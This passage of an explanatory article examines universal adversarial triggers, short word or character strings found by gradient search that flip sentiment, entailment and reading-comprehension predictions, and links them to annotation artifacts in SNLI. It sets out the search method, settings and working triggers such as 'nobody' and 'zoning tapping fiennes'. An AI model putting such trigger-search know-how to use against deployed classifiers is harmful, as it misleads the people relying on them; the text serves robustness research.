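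Wallace and colleagues loosely based their version on the method in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which was used to attack one film review at a time. Each word to be replaced was swapped for the dictionary word whose direction from the original best matched the signs of the gradient. Changing about nine words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made an LSTM misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. The approach can clearly work when the attacker may change many words and tailor them to each text.

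In the 2026 rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, three-word triggers found by taking a gradient step and then moving to the nearest word reduced accuracy on positive reviews only to 68.0%, compared with 8.6% for the linear estimate with re-scoring. A better step size might have narrowed the gap. Much of the linear estimate's advantage probably comes from measuring the loss of many candidates, since random word search, which also does this, reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

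### What changes from task to task

Only the loss and the choice of tokens depend on the task. For sentiment and entailment, the loss is the cross-entropy for the target label. For SQuAD, the attacker first chooses the answer to plant, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searches only for the words around it. The loss is the usual sum of the cross-entropies for the start and end positions, calculated for the planted answer instead of the correct one. Lowering this loss raises the product of the start and end probabilities, which BiDAF uses to rank spans. Wallace and colleagues searched on 2,000 examples held out from the training data and measured success on the development set.

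To find triggers that work on more than one model, the search averages gradients across several models as well as several texts. For SNLI, the models were ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). Averaging their gradients makes sense only if the models share an embedding space, so that each position in the gradients corresponds to the same embedding dimension. ESIM and DA both used GloVe embeddings.

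In the worked example, suppose a second model has a gradient of (−1, 3). Its scores are −0.4 for A and −1.8 for B. Averaging these with the first model's scores gives −1.1 for A and −1.7 for B, so B now comes first. A would have been a good choice against the first model only.

For SQuAD, another search used both the original BiDAF and a second copy trained from a different random starting point. The resulting trigger for "who" questions succeeded less often against the original BiDAF (34.4% instead of 48.3%) but more often against the version with character-level word vectors (33.5% instead of 15.4%), which the search had not used.

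ELMo's vectors are fixed only for characters, so Wallace and colleagues attacked the sentiment classifier that uses it by searching over characters. They built a single four-character "word" to put in front of the review, starting from "aaaa". They allowed only the 94 printable characters of basic English text, which ruled out symbols such as "£" and the special markers for the beginning and end of a word. This left about 78 million possible combinations.

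This is close to the original use of HotFlip, whose results suggest why strange character strings can be effective. A model that builds word vectors from characters produces a vector for any string, and a small change in spelling can change that vector a lot. In the classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, changing "local" to "loral" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "moral".

### Settings, starting points and restarts

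Wallace and colleagues used the following settings:

| Attack | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, word2vec | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| SST, ELMo | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| SNLI | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| SQuAD | "the" repeated around the planted answer | 20 | 5 |

They kept these numbers small because they had few GPUs, and they expected larger values to give stronger triggers. The reported success rates are therefore better read as the result of a modest search than as an upper limit. This matters least for SNLI, where the trigger is a single word. There are no combinations to miss, and an attacker with some time could test the entire vocabulary with forward passes.

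The starting words made little difference. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the word closest to the average of all embeddings, and got similar results. When they restarted the search several times from random words, the runs ended with similar losses, and they concluded that many effective triggers exist. Their SNLI attacks support this, since they found several different words that worked for the same label, whereas similar losses alone could also mean that every run had found the same words. *MINIMAL* (2021), which ran much the same search without any real data, deliberately varied the starting words and trigger length to get several triggers.

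If many triggers work about equally well, the exact words found in one run are partly due to chance, so finding "fiennes" rather than some other name is weak evidence about the model. A pattern shared by many triggers for the same label is better evidence.

The restarts agreed here, but they do not in every search of this kind. In the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, runs of greedy coordinate gradient from the same starting text often ended far apart, with a typical gap between the best and worst run of a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from text the language model had written beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. But their targets were much narrower. Some of the directions they studied may respond to just one token in the vocabulary, whereas many words can push a film review toward "negative".

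## Triggers that reverse sentiment predictions

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut the accuracy of Wallace and colleagues' word2vec classifier on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A second search, aimed at the label "positive", found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. With only two labels, every error is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rates were 70.9% and 76.4%. These rates slightly overstate the triggers' effect, since the classifier mislabelled about one review in seven without any trigger. In relative terms, accuracy fell by about 66% on positive reviews and 73% on negative ones.

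Longer triggers reduced accuracy further, but with diminishing returns. A one-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 percentage points, to 46%. Adding two more words cut it by another 17 points, and adding seven more after that cut it by 16, to 13%.

Against the classifier with ELMo embeddings, the four-character string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" lowered it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. Both results are close to 50%, so the strings may only have made the classifier's predictions random. Adding "u^{b" to negative reviews would test this, because accuracy should rise if the string pushes predictions toward "negative" and fall if it makes them random. The published figures cover only the reviews that each string was meant to flip. The word triggers don't have this ambiguity, because random predictions can't bring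 accuracy down to 29%.

The ELMo strings also count against the idea that triggers expose patterns in the training data. Critics don't write "u^{b", so the classifier can hardly have learned from reviews that it signals a bad film. Perhaps it learned something about pieces of the string, or perhaps the search found a spelling whose vector the classifier happens to treat as negative.

### The ban on sentiment words

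Wallace and colleagues kept the search from using any word on a published list of positive and negative words. They reasoned that it would otherwise return degenerate triggers, such as "amazing" to flip the prediction for a negative review to positive.

Arockiaraj and colleagues mention no such ban in their rerun of the search, and it returned exactly this kind of trigger. They compared it with several simpler attacks, all on the SST development set:

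| Method | Added to positive reviews | Accuracy | Added to negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% | | 89.3% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9.3% |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20.3% |
| Chosen by hand | bad bad bad | 37.8% | "positive", repeated | 47.2% |
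| Frequent words | bad, much, characters | 38.1% | good, funny, comedy | 44.2% |

On positive reviews, the random search came within three points of the gradient search, a difference of 12 reviews out of 444.

It's debatable whether most of these results count as errors. Scoring still counts "positive" as the correct label after "sucks lifeless lifeless" is added to the front of a review, even though the text now contains harsh criticism as well as praise. A classifier that answers "negative" is at least responding to what "lifeless" means. A fair criticism is that it gives three disconnected words more weight than a whole sentence of praise.

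Arockiaraj and colleagues also developed a version of the search that favours common grammatical patterns and phrases that a language model rates as likely. It produced the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 4%. Several of the reviews that were still classified as positive already contained a reversal, such as "frustrating and still oddly likable". The researchers suspect that the classifier has learned to give more weight to whatever follows a word like "but" or "still". If so, it uses sentence structure to some extent, though they printed only five of the reviews that were still classified correctly, and two of those contain no reversal.

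The "bad bad bad" row is the most informative in the table. More than a third of the positive reviews were still classified correctly with that phrase added, while "zoning tapping fiennes" left only 29.1% correct in the 2019 experiment. The two numbers come from separately trained classifiers, but Arockiaraj and colleagues started from the code that Wallace and colleagues had published, so a rough comparison is reasonable. It suggests that a classifier can react more strongly to words unrelated to a film's quality than to the word "bad", which is the kind of failure the ban was meant to isolate. This may be partly because "bad" also appears in favourable reviews, for example in "not bad", and is therefore a weaker signal than its meaning suggests.

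Without the ban, the 8.6% and 29.1% figures measure different things. Arockiaraj and colleagues nevertheless call their results directly comparable with those of 2019, because they used the same data and split.

Two other studies ran the search of Wallace and colleagues against their own classifiers and said that they had excluded the words on the same list:

| Study | Added to positive reviews | Accuracy | Added to negative reviews | Accuracy |
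|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% → 29.1% | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% → 23.6% |
| Song and colleagues | drown soggy timeout | 89.0% → 18.9% | vividly riveting soar | 82.6% → 9.1% |
| *MINIMAL* | worthless endurance useless | 93.6% → 9.6% | kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable | 80.3% → 7.9% |

The ban on sentiment words evidently let some through. "Riveting" praises a film even if it isn't on the list of banned words, and the last row contains "worthless", "useless" and "enjoyable", which is hard to reconcile with any working ban. Accuracy also falls lower in the rows with more openly evaluative words. The studies used different classifiers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason to read a trigger's words before judging the attack by its reported accuracy.

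With the list applied, random sampling was much less effective. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the best of 256 random three-word strings left accuracy at 49.2% on positive reviews and 32.8% on negative ones, compared with 18.9% and 9.1% for the gradient search. Their own method generates natural-sounding phrases. One of these, "combined energy efficiency", left accuracy on negative reviews at 20.0%. Random search probably worked much better for Arockiaraj and colleagues because they allowed insults and compliments, although the two studies may also have sampled different numbers of strings.

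### Comedies, actors and directors

The 2019 triggers contain a film genre ("comedy"), the surname of two well-known actors ("fiennes") and a character from the comedy *Animal House* ("blutarsky"). The classifier may have learned which genres and people critics like, but this is a conjecture. Wallace and colleagues checked their entailment and reading comprehension triggers against the training data, but reported no such check for sentiment. They also did not report the effect of each word on its own, so "fiennes" may have contributed little.

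There is a little evidence that "comedy" is more common in positive sentences. When Arockiaraj and colleagues counted words in the positive training sentences, leaving out function words and very common ones such as "film", "comedy" was among the top three. But the count covered only positive sentences, so critics may use the word about as often in negative ones. The attack with frequent words is also inconclusive. "Bad, much, characters" did almost exactly as much damage as "bad bad bad"; the results differed by one review. Either "much" and "characters" push predictions toward "negative" about as strongly as two more copies of "bad", or the first "bad" causes nearly all the damage in both triggers. Testing "bad" alone would have distinguished these explanations.

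The usual measure for such a check is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose half of all training sentences are positive, and "comedy" occurs in 30 positive sentences and 10 negative ones. Its PMI with "positive" is log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41. If "blutarsky" occurs once, in a positive sentence, its PMI is higher, at log(1/0.5), or 0.69, even though one sentence is too little evidence. Researchers therefore add a constant to every count. With 10 added, "comedy" scores about 0.29 and "blutarsky" about 0.05.

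These counts are invented, but they show why PMI would be a poor test for names. Song and colleagues report that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary inputs. After smoothing, a very rare word gets a score near zero even if it strongly affects the classifier's prediction. A low PMI for "fiennes" would then show only that the word is rare in the dataset.

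Because the name is rare, the classifier is also less likely to have learned much about it. Its word2vec vector presumably lies near those of other actors' names, and the classifier may treat them all similarly. But the classifier can't have a single rule for film-related names, since "fiennes" appeared in a trigger for "negative" and "blutarsky" in one for "positive".

### Triggers found without any reviews

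*MINIMAL*, whose main experiment used no real reviews, found more names. The attack first makes artificial reviews, using the same gradient method to choose words that make the classifier as confident as possible in one label. For "positive", this gave strings such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". It then runs the ordinary trigger search with 300 of these strings in place of the 900 real reviews.

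Triggers found without real reviews were about as effective as those found with them. "Useless endurance useless" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 9.6%, the same as "worthless endurance useless", which was found with real reviews. On negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" reduced accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 7.9% for the trigger found with real reviews. "Endurance" and "hickenlooper" appear in triggers from both searches, so their effect doesn't depend on the particular reviews used. This is not very surprising, because both searches attacked the same classifier.

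Transfer gives better evidence about the training data. *MINIMAL* tested the same two triggers on a classifier with ELMo embeddings. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. The drop on positive reviews is weak evidence, since any decent sentiment classifier should respond to "useless". The drop on negative reviews is more interesting because that trigger includes Hickenlooper and Gaghan, film directors' surnames that express no praise. If the names contributed to the drop, both classifiers probably learned to react to them from the reviews they were both trained on, since their embeddings differ. But "compassionately" may have caused much of the drop, and *MINIMAL* didn't test the names without it.

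*MINIMAL* includes a PMI analysis for SST, but it covers the artificial reviews rather than the triggers. Words in the artificial positive reviews had an average PMI percentile of 73.9 for "positive", and those in the negative ones 78.0 for "negative". "Beautifully", "wonderful", "dull" and "worst" were all above the 99.9th percentile. These words also had low entropy, meaning that the label of a sentence containing one of them is easy to predict. This confirms that the classifier had learned which words express praise and blame. It would have to learn that to do the task properly, so the results don't show whether it also learned accidental patterns.

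For entailment, the researchers added words from the artificial texts for one label to real examples of another and measured how often the prediction changed. They skipped this experiment for SST because sentiment words were bound to change the score.

### Tests for accidental sentiment words

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) aimed to distinguish words that express sentiment from words that only happen to correlate with it. They illustrated the problem with a review that calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but says that "this time he just didn't do it for me". A classifier labels the review positive because it has learned to associate Spielberg's name with good reviews.

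They first ranked words by how much attention a BERT classifier paid to them. They then compared the ranking on SST with one on Yelp reviews and kept the words that mattered much more for films, reasoning that "great" should matter everywhere but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Finally, they replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept the words for which this changed the classifier's accuracy most. Three annotators then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment of the sentences it came from.

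After the first step, the annotators judged only 2% of the top 50 SST words to be shortcuts, since the leading words were ones like "terrific", "impeccable" and "heartfelt". After all three steps the share was 32%, and the confirmed shortcuts included "sitcom", "recycled" and "seal". For a classifier of kitchenware reviews, 78% of the top words were shortcuts even after the first step, many of them brand names. So SST does contain accidental patterns that a classifier picks up, and "sitcom" is close in meaning to "comedy", but the classifier relied mostly on words that a person would also use. Removing the confirmed shortcuts from SST and retraining barely changed accuracy on product reviews. Wang and colleagues found that it rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchenware and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics.

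This doesn't rule out a problem with the names in the triggers, because Wang and colleagues deliberately scored rare words lower. A word that occurs only a handful of times can't matter much for ordinary reviews, regardless of its effect when an attacker puts it at the start of every review.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined which words lie close together in a classifier's internal representation, and found the name "Spielberg" among words of genuine praise. The conjecture about "blutarsky" and "hickenlooper" depends on the same kind of association, but Spielberg is a much more famous name.

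*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether a BERT classifier depends on particular words in SST sentences. A language model proposed patterns that might predict the label, and the ten that passed statistical checks were all lists of sentiment words or phrases, such as "best", "terrific" and "perfect". For the five patterns with enough examples, another language model rewrote sentences to remove the listed words while keeping the meaning. The classifier's probability for the associated label changed by only 0.26 percentage points on average, and none of the five effects was statistically significant.

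Ravuru and Srivastava conclude at one point that the classifier had learned to ignore these words. That conclusion is too strong, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning has to express the same praise in other words, and the classifier may respond to those just as strongly. The result does suggest that BERT doesn't depend on a few particular words, at least in the one training run they tested. They expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The same procedure had a different result in entailment, where a negative word in the hypothesis doesn't by itself make the hypothesis false. Removing such words from MultiNLI hypotheses lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

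## Giveaway words in entailment datasets

In SNLI, negative words often occur with the contradiction label because of how people wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on this data can therefore learn to associate negative words with contradiction.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

Bowman and colleagues took their captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 fairly literal descriptions of some 30,000 photos. They hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false, without seeing the photo. The example of the two dogs running through a field comes from the workers' instructions.

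Someone who has to do this for many captions will look for methods that work on almost any of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found traces of such methods. The hypotheses in this table all belong to one SNLI caption, in which a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock:

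| Label | Hypothesis | Worker's method | Words it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | make the caption vaguer | animal, instrument, outdoors, least |
| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | add a purpose, a mood or some other detail | because, sad, tall, favorite |
| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | deny the caption or describe something incompatible with it | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

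Giveaway words are words whose presence alone makes one label much more likely in the dataset. "Sleeping" is common in contradictions because the captions mostly describe activities, and a sleeping person can't be doing any of them. "Cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photos show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their true example was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of entailment. The possibly true example added a purpose ("to catch a stick"). In the false example, the pets were on a couch, and "couch" is a giveaway word for contradiction.

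A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. About half of the hypotheses with five or fewer tokens are entailments, and half of those with 12 or more are neutral, presumably because workers added details.

Some of these patterns would exist even in a carefully made dataset. A vague sentence is true of more photos than a specific one, and "animal" does follow from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues stress that the giveaway words don't make any individual example wrong. The problem is that the sample has too many examples of a few kinds. Deleting the easy examples can backfire. Removing every contradiction containing "no", for example, would leave the word only in neutral and entailment pairs, making it a giveaway for those labels.

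### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only model is an entailment classifier trained and tested without the premise. If the labels depended only on how the premise and hypothesis relate, the model could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues used a Bi-LSTM. Both groups tested SNLI and MultiNLI, whose "matched" examples come from the same genres as its training data and whose "mismatched" examples come from others. The table gives accuracies:

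| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Gururangan and colleagues also trained a version of the Decomposable Attention model without the premise and got similar results. So at least one of the designs that Wallace and colleagues later attacked can learn these clues.

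Gururangan and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe two thirds of SNLI as classifiable from artifacts, because a third of the answers would be right by chance. Suppose a classifier guesses at random whenever it finds no clue. To score 67%, it needs clues that settle about half of the pairs, since 0.5 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.67. For MultiNLI, the same calculation gives about 30%. In reality, many clues only make a label more or less likely, so there is no sharp division between pairs with and without clues.

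Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six. The relative gains were by far the largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE), like SNLI, is built from photo captions, but its makers produced the hypotheses by simplifying existing captions, and people only judged the labels. The hypothesis-only model got 42.4% on MPE, the same as the share of the most common label. This supports the view that writing hypotheses to fit a label creates the artifacts, although MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, so the model also had much less data to learn from.

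A high hypothesis-only score doesn't always mean there is an artifact. On a dataset about the properties of participants in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while always guessing the most common label scored 65.4%. The model correctly accepted a hypothesis that experts were sentient and rejected one that a campaign was sentient. Anyone who knows what the words mean could do the same without a premise. But nothing in the meaning of "nobody" or "sleeping" makes a sentence false.

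These experiments show what a model could learn from the hypotheses, which may differ from what a model with both sentences does learn. To examine this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. They then tested ordinary entailment models on both parts of SNLI:

| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
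|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |

They concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", and the gap of more than 20 points suggests that the hypothesis strongly influences their predictions. But fastText got every hard pair wrong by construction, so a model that reproduced its guesses would score zero on those pairs. These models scored about 70%, which is evidence that they also use the premise. The hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. The gap was wider on the matched MultiNLI examples, where Decomposable Attention scored 85.3% on easy pairs and 55.8% on hard ones.

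### How to measure a giveaway word

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word gives away a label by the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}$$

Gururangan and colleagues used PMI. Dividing the top and bottom of the PMI formula by the probability of the word gives

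$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{label} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{label})}.$$

When the three labels are equally common, the two measures therefore rank words identically, and PMI can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10.

Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses of a balanced three-label dataset, and 96 of them are contradictions. The conditional probability of contradiction given the word is 0.96, and the PMI is ln(0.96/0.333), or about 1.06. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every word-label count. With that change, the word has 196 contradictions out of 400 occurrences, which lowers the conditional probability to 0.49 and the PMI to about 0.39.

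As with the film reviews, smoothing lowers the scores of rare words most, because it adds 300 imaginary occurrences of every word, spread evenly over the labels. The next table shows the effect on four words. The first two are invented, and the others use counts that Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, took from 133,629 SNLI training pairs.

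| Word | Contradictions / all occurrences | p(contradiction \| word) | PMI | Smoothed PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very rare word | 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| word in the example | 96 / 100 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| "Nobody" | about 551 / 592 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| "sleeping" | about 1,467 / 1,747 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smoothing exactly reverses the order. Small counts can mislead even for a strong giveaway word. For example, in the smaller sample that Poliak and colleagues used, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. They handled rare words differently, ignoring any that occurred fewer than five times and listing the rest by frequency.

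The order of "Nobody" and "sleeping" is less meaningful, because it depends on how large the added constant is relative to the dataset. The full training set has about four times as many pairs. If both counts were four times as large, adding 100 would leave "Nobody" ahead, at 0.95 to 0.90. A word's exact PMI rank is therefore less informative than whether it is near the top.

Strong giveaway words are also uncommon. Each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions. A hypothesis-only model must therefore combine many weak or rare clues to reach 67% accuracy.

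### Other ways of collecting hypotheses

Changing the annotators' task can remove some giveaway words. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared the usual method with four alternatives, collecting 8,500 training examples with each. In one, annotators read a paragraph instead of a sentence. In two others, they edited prefilled text, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. In the last, they wrote sentences that were true or false of the premise but did not have the same relation to a second, similar sentence.

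All four alternatives weakened the links between words and labels at least slightly. Editing a copy of the premise weakened them most and largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. But the researchers mainly wanted data that would help models learn other language tasks, and the usual method was still the best of the five for this. Having fewer artifacts did not make the data more useful, at least at this dataset size.

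In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used software to pair existing sentences, so that workers only chose the label. The software paired similar sentences, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its foreign-language counterpart. Negation words disappeared from the top of the lists of giveaway words, but other words replaced them. Among the paired Wikipedia sentences, the words most typical of contradiction were "census", "population" and "2010", with PMIs of 0.82 to 0.88. Among the Wikipedia hypotheses that workers wrote, they were "any", "not" and "never", with PMIs of 0.96 to 1.18.

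Word overlap between the two sentences also became a much stronger clue to entailment. It averaged 47% for entailments and 22% to 23% for the other labels in the paired news sentences, compared with 24% and 18% when workers wrote the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this kind of clue, which depends on both sentences.

Vania and colleagues' entailment results only partly support their conclusion that written examples are much better training data than paired ones. Averaged over nine test sets, RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 56.6% after training on written news examples and 52.8% after training on paired ones. With Wikipedia examples, it scored 53.6% after training on written ones and 53.8% after training on paired ones. The evidence for written examples is stronger when the data serve as preparation for other tasks, where RoBERTa did clearly worse after training on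 the paired sentences.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write such datasets much more cheaply than people, but their hypotheses contain similar giveaways. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers using BERT and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from individual words.

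| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Bad labels don't explain GPT-4's result. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4 wrote very similar examples again and again. "Swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses, and the counts imply that about a third of its contradictions contain the word "swimming".

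The models' hypotheses also resembled the crowd workers'. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on those by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Some giveaway words came straight from the examples in the instructions, including "catch" in Llama 2's neutral hypotheses and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, restricted naive Bayes to the ten most informative words in each dataset. The classifier still scored above 60% on the hypotheses from every language model, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. SNLI's clues are spread over many words, perhaps because thousands of people with different habits wrote it.

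The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. SNLI's workers could read an FAQ that warned them not to reuse sentences, while the models handled each caption separately, without that warning or access to their earlier sentences. Proebsting and Poliak also tried only one prompt, and all three models date from 2023. A newer model instructed to vary its sentences might do better, but someone would have to check, since accurate labels alone would not reveal the problem.

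### Measurements from 2026

SNLI has not changed, and its giveaway words are still easy to find. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main contradiction clues for a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. The model's accuracy figures are less dependable because the paper gives 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table, both well below what simpler classifiers achieved in 2018.

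*SEA-NLI* (2026), a newer dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, may still contain giveaway words, although its paper concludes that it is robust against simple artifacts. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B had F1 scores of 77% to 88% with both sentences but only 21% to 29% with the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% that the paper gives as chance. But the researchers appear to have prompted the models without training them on the hypotheses, so the models could not learn from them which words go with which label. A model without a premise can also score low by always answering "neutral", which gives only about 17% on a balanced dataset if F1 is an average over the three labels. A classifier trained on *SEA-NLI* hypotheses, like the 2018 classifiers, would be a much stricter test.

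## Single words that change entailment predictions

An attacker can use SNLI's giveaway words as an obvious way to change a model's answer. Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers using two models, ESIM and DA. They placed the triggers before the hypothesis and tested them on both models and on a third, DA with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search.

| Trigger | Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo | DA's most common answer with the trigger |
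|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | entailment | 89.5% → 0.03% | 89.5% → 0.15% | 90.9% → 0.50% | contradiction (99.43%) |
| championship | entailment | 89.5% → 0.83% | 89.5% → 0.06% | 90.9% → 0.77% | neutral (98.4%) |
| nobody | neutral | 84.6% → 0.5% | 79.7% → 8.5% | 83.0% → 13.6% | contradiction (91.5%) |
| sleeps | neutral | 84.6% → 4.6% | 79.7% → 14.8% | 83.0% → 22.3% | contradiction (85.1%) |
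| joyously | contradiction | 86.3% → 73.3% | 84.8% → 70.9% | 85.2% → 60.7% | contradiction (70.9%) |

The paper lists the five best triggers for each label. On average, they lowered accuracy by 89 to 90 points on entailment pairs, 64 to 81 points on neutral pairs and 8 to 19 points on contradiction pairs, depending on the model.

Wallace and colleagues say that the ELMo model lost the most accuracy, although they never targeted it. This is true for entailment pairs and contradictions, but on neutral pairs ESIM lost 81 points and the ELMo model 64. The ELMo model has the same design and training data as one of the two models used in the search, so it was a fairly easy test of transfer.

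The trigger also determines which wrong answer the model gives. On entailment pairs, "nobody" and "never" made DA answer "contradiction" more than 95% of the time, while "sad", "scared" and "championship" made it answer "neutral" at least 94% of the time. This fits the crowd workers' habit of adding a mood or another detail to make a hypothesis neutral. The wrong answers would probably not depend so consistently on the trigger if the extra word had merely confused the model.

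None of the published triggers made DA answer "entailment" more often. It wrongly gave this answer for 11.7% of neutral pairs without a trigger and for 0.01% with "nobody". (Two column headings in the paper's appendix seem to be swapped for these pairs, since the figures match the reported accuracies only if the first column is neutral.) For contradictions, DA answered "entailment" 5.1% of the time without a trigger and between 0.03% and 2.9% of the time with one. Where accuracy on contradictions fell, it was because DA answered "neutral" more often, as it did for 29% of those beginning with "joyously".

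### Do the triggers match the giveaway words?

Wallace and colleagues compared the triggers with the data in two ways. First, they ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by their smoothed PMI with each label and looked up ten trigger words for each target label:

| Target label | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Other triggers, with percentile |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cats, nothing, sleeps, never, aliens, alien, zombies, none | |
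| neutral | winning, vacation, favorite, brothers, siblings, joyously, nervous, anniversary | underpaid (75), adoptive (27) |
| entailment | least, near, device, objects, not | calories (85), abilities (69), exert (60), environments (31), conspicuous (22) |

Of the 30 trigger words, 23 are above the 95th percentile for PMI, and "nobody" has the highest PMI of all with contradiction. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a word at the 98th percentile would still rank below about 600 others. Even so, if the triggers had nothing to do with PMI, only one or two of the 30 should have been above the 95th percentile.

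Five of the seven exceptions were aimed at entailment, a label the attack could hardly ever produce. "Conspicuous" may therefore have been only the most effective of several weak candidates, and its low rank would then be weak evidence. "Adoptive" is a more interesting exception because it was aimed at neutral, although the paper doesn't report how well it worked. The word is probably rare in SNLI, so smoothing would have pulled its PMI toward zero.

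A rare word can act as a trigger if its embedding resembles that of a common giveaway word. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, point out that DA keeps its GloVe vectors fixed during training. If the vector for "adoptive" is close to those for "siblings" and "brothers", DA will process "adoptive" much like those two words, even if that word rarely appeared in training hypotheses. In that case, the PMI table underestimates how much the triggers depend on patterns in the data.

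"Not" is at the 96th percentile for entailment, which is harder to explain. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) found that 58.4% of SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions and only 20.0% were entailments.

For the second comparison, Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and put words with the highest PMI for contradiction directly in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This result is more persuasive than the percentiles because someone with only the dataset could have picked these words by counting. It also shows that negation isn't essential, since neither "tv" nor "naked" is a negation.

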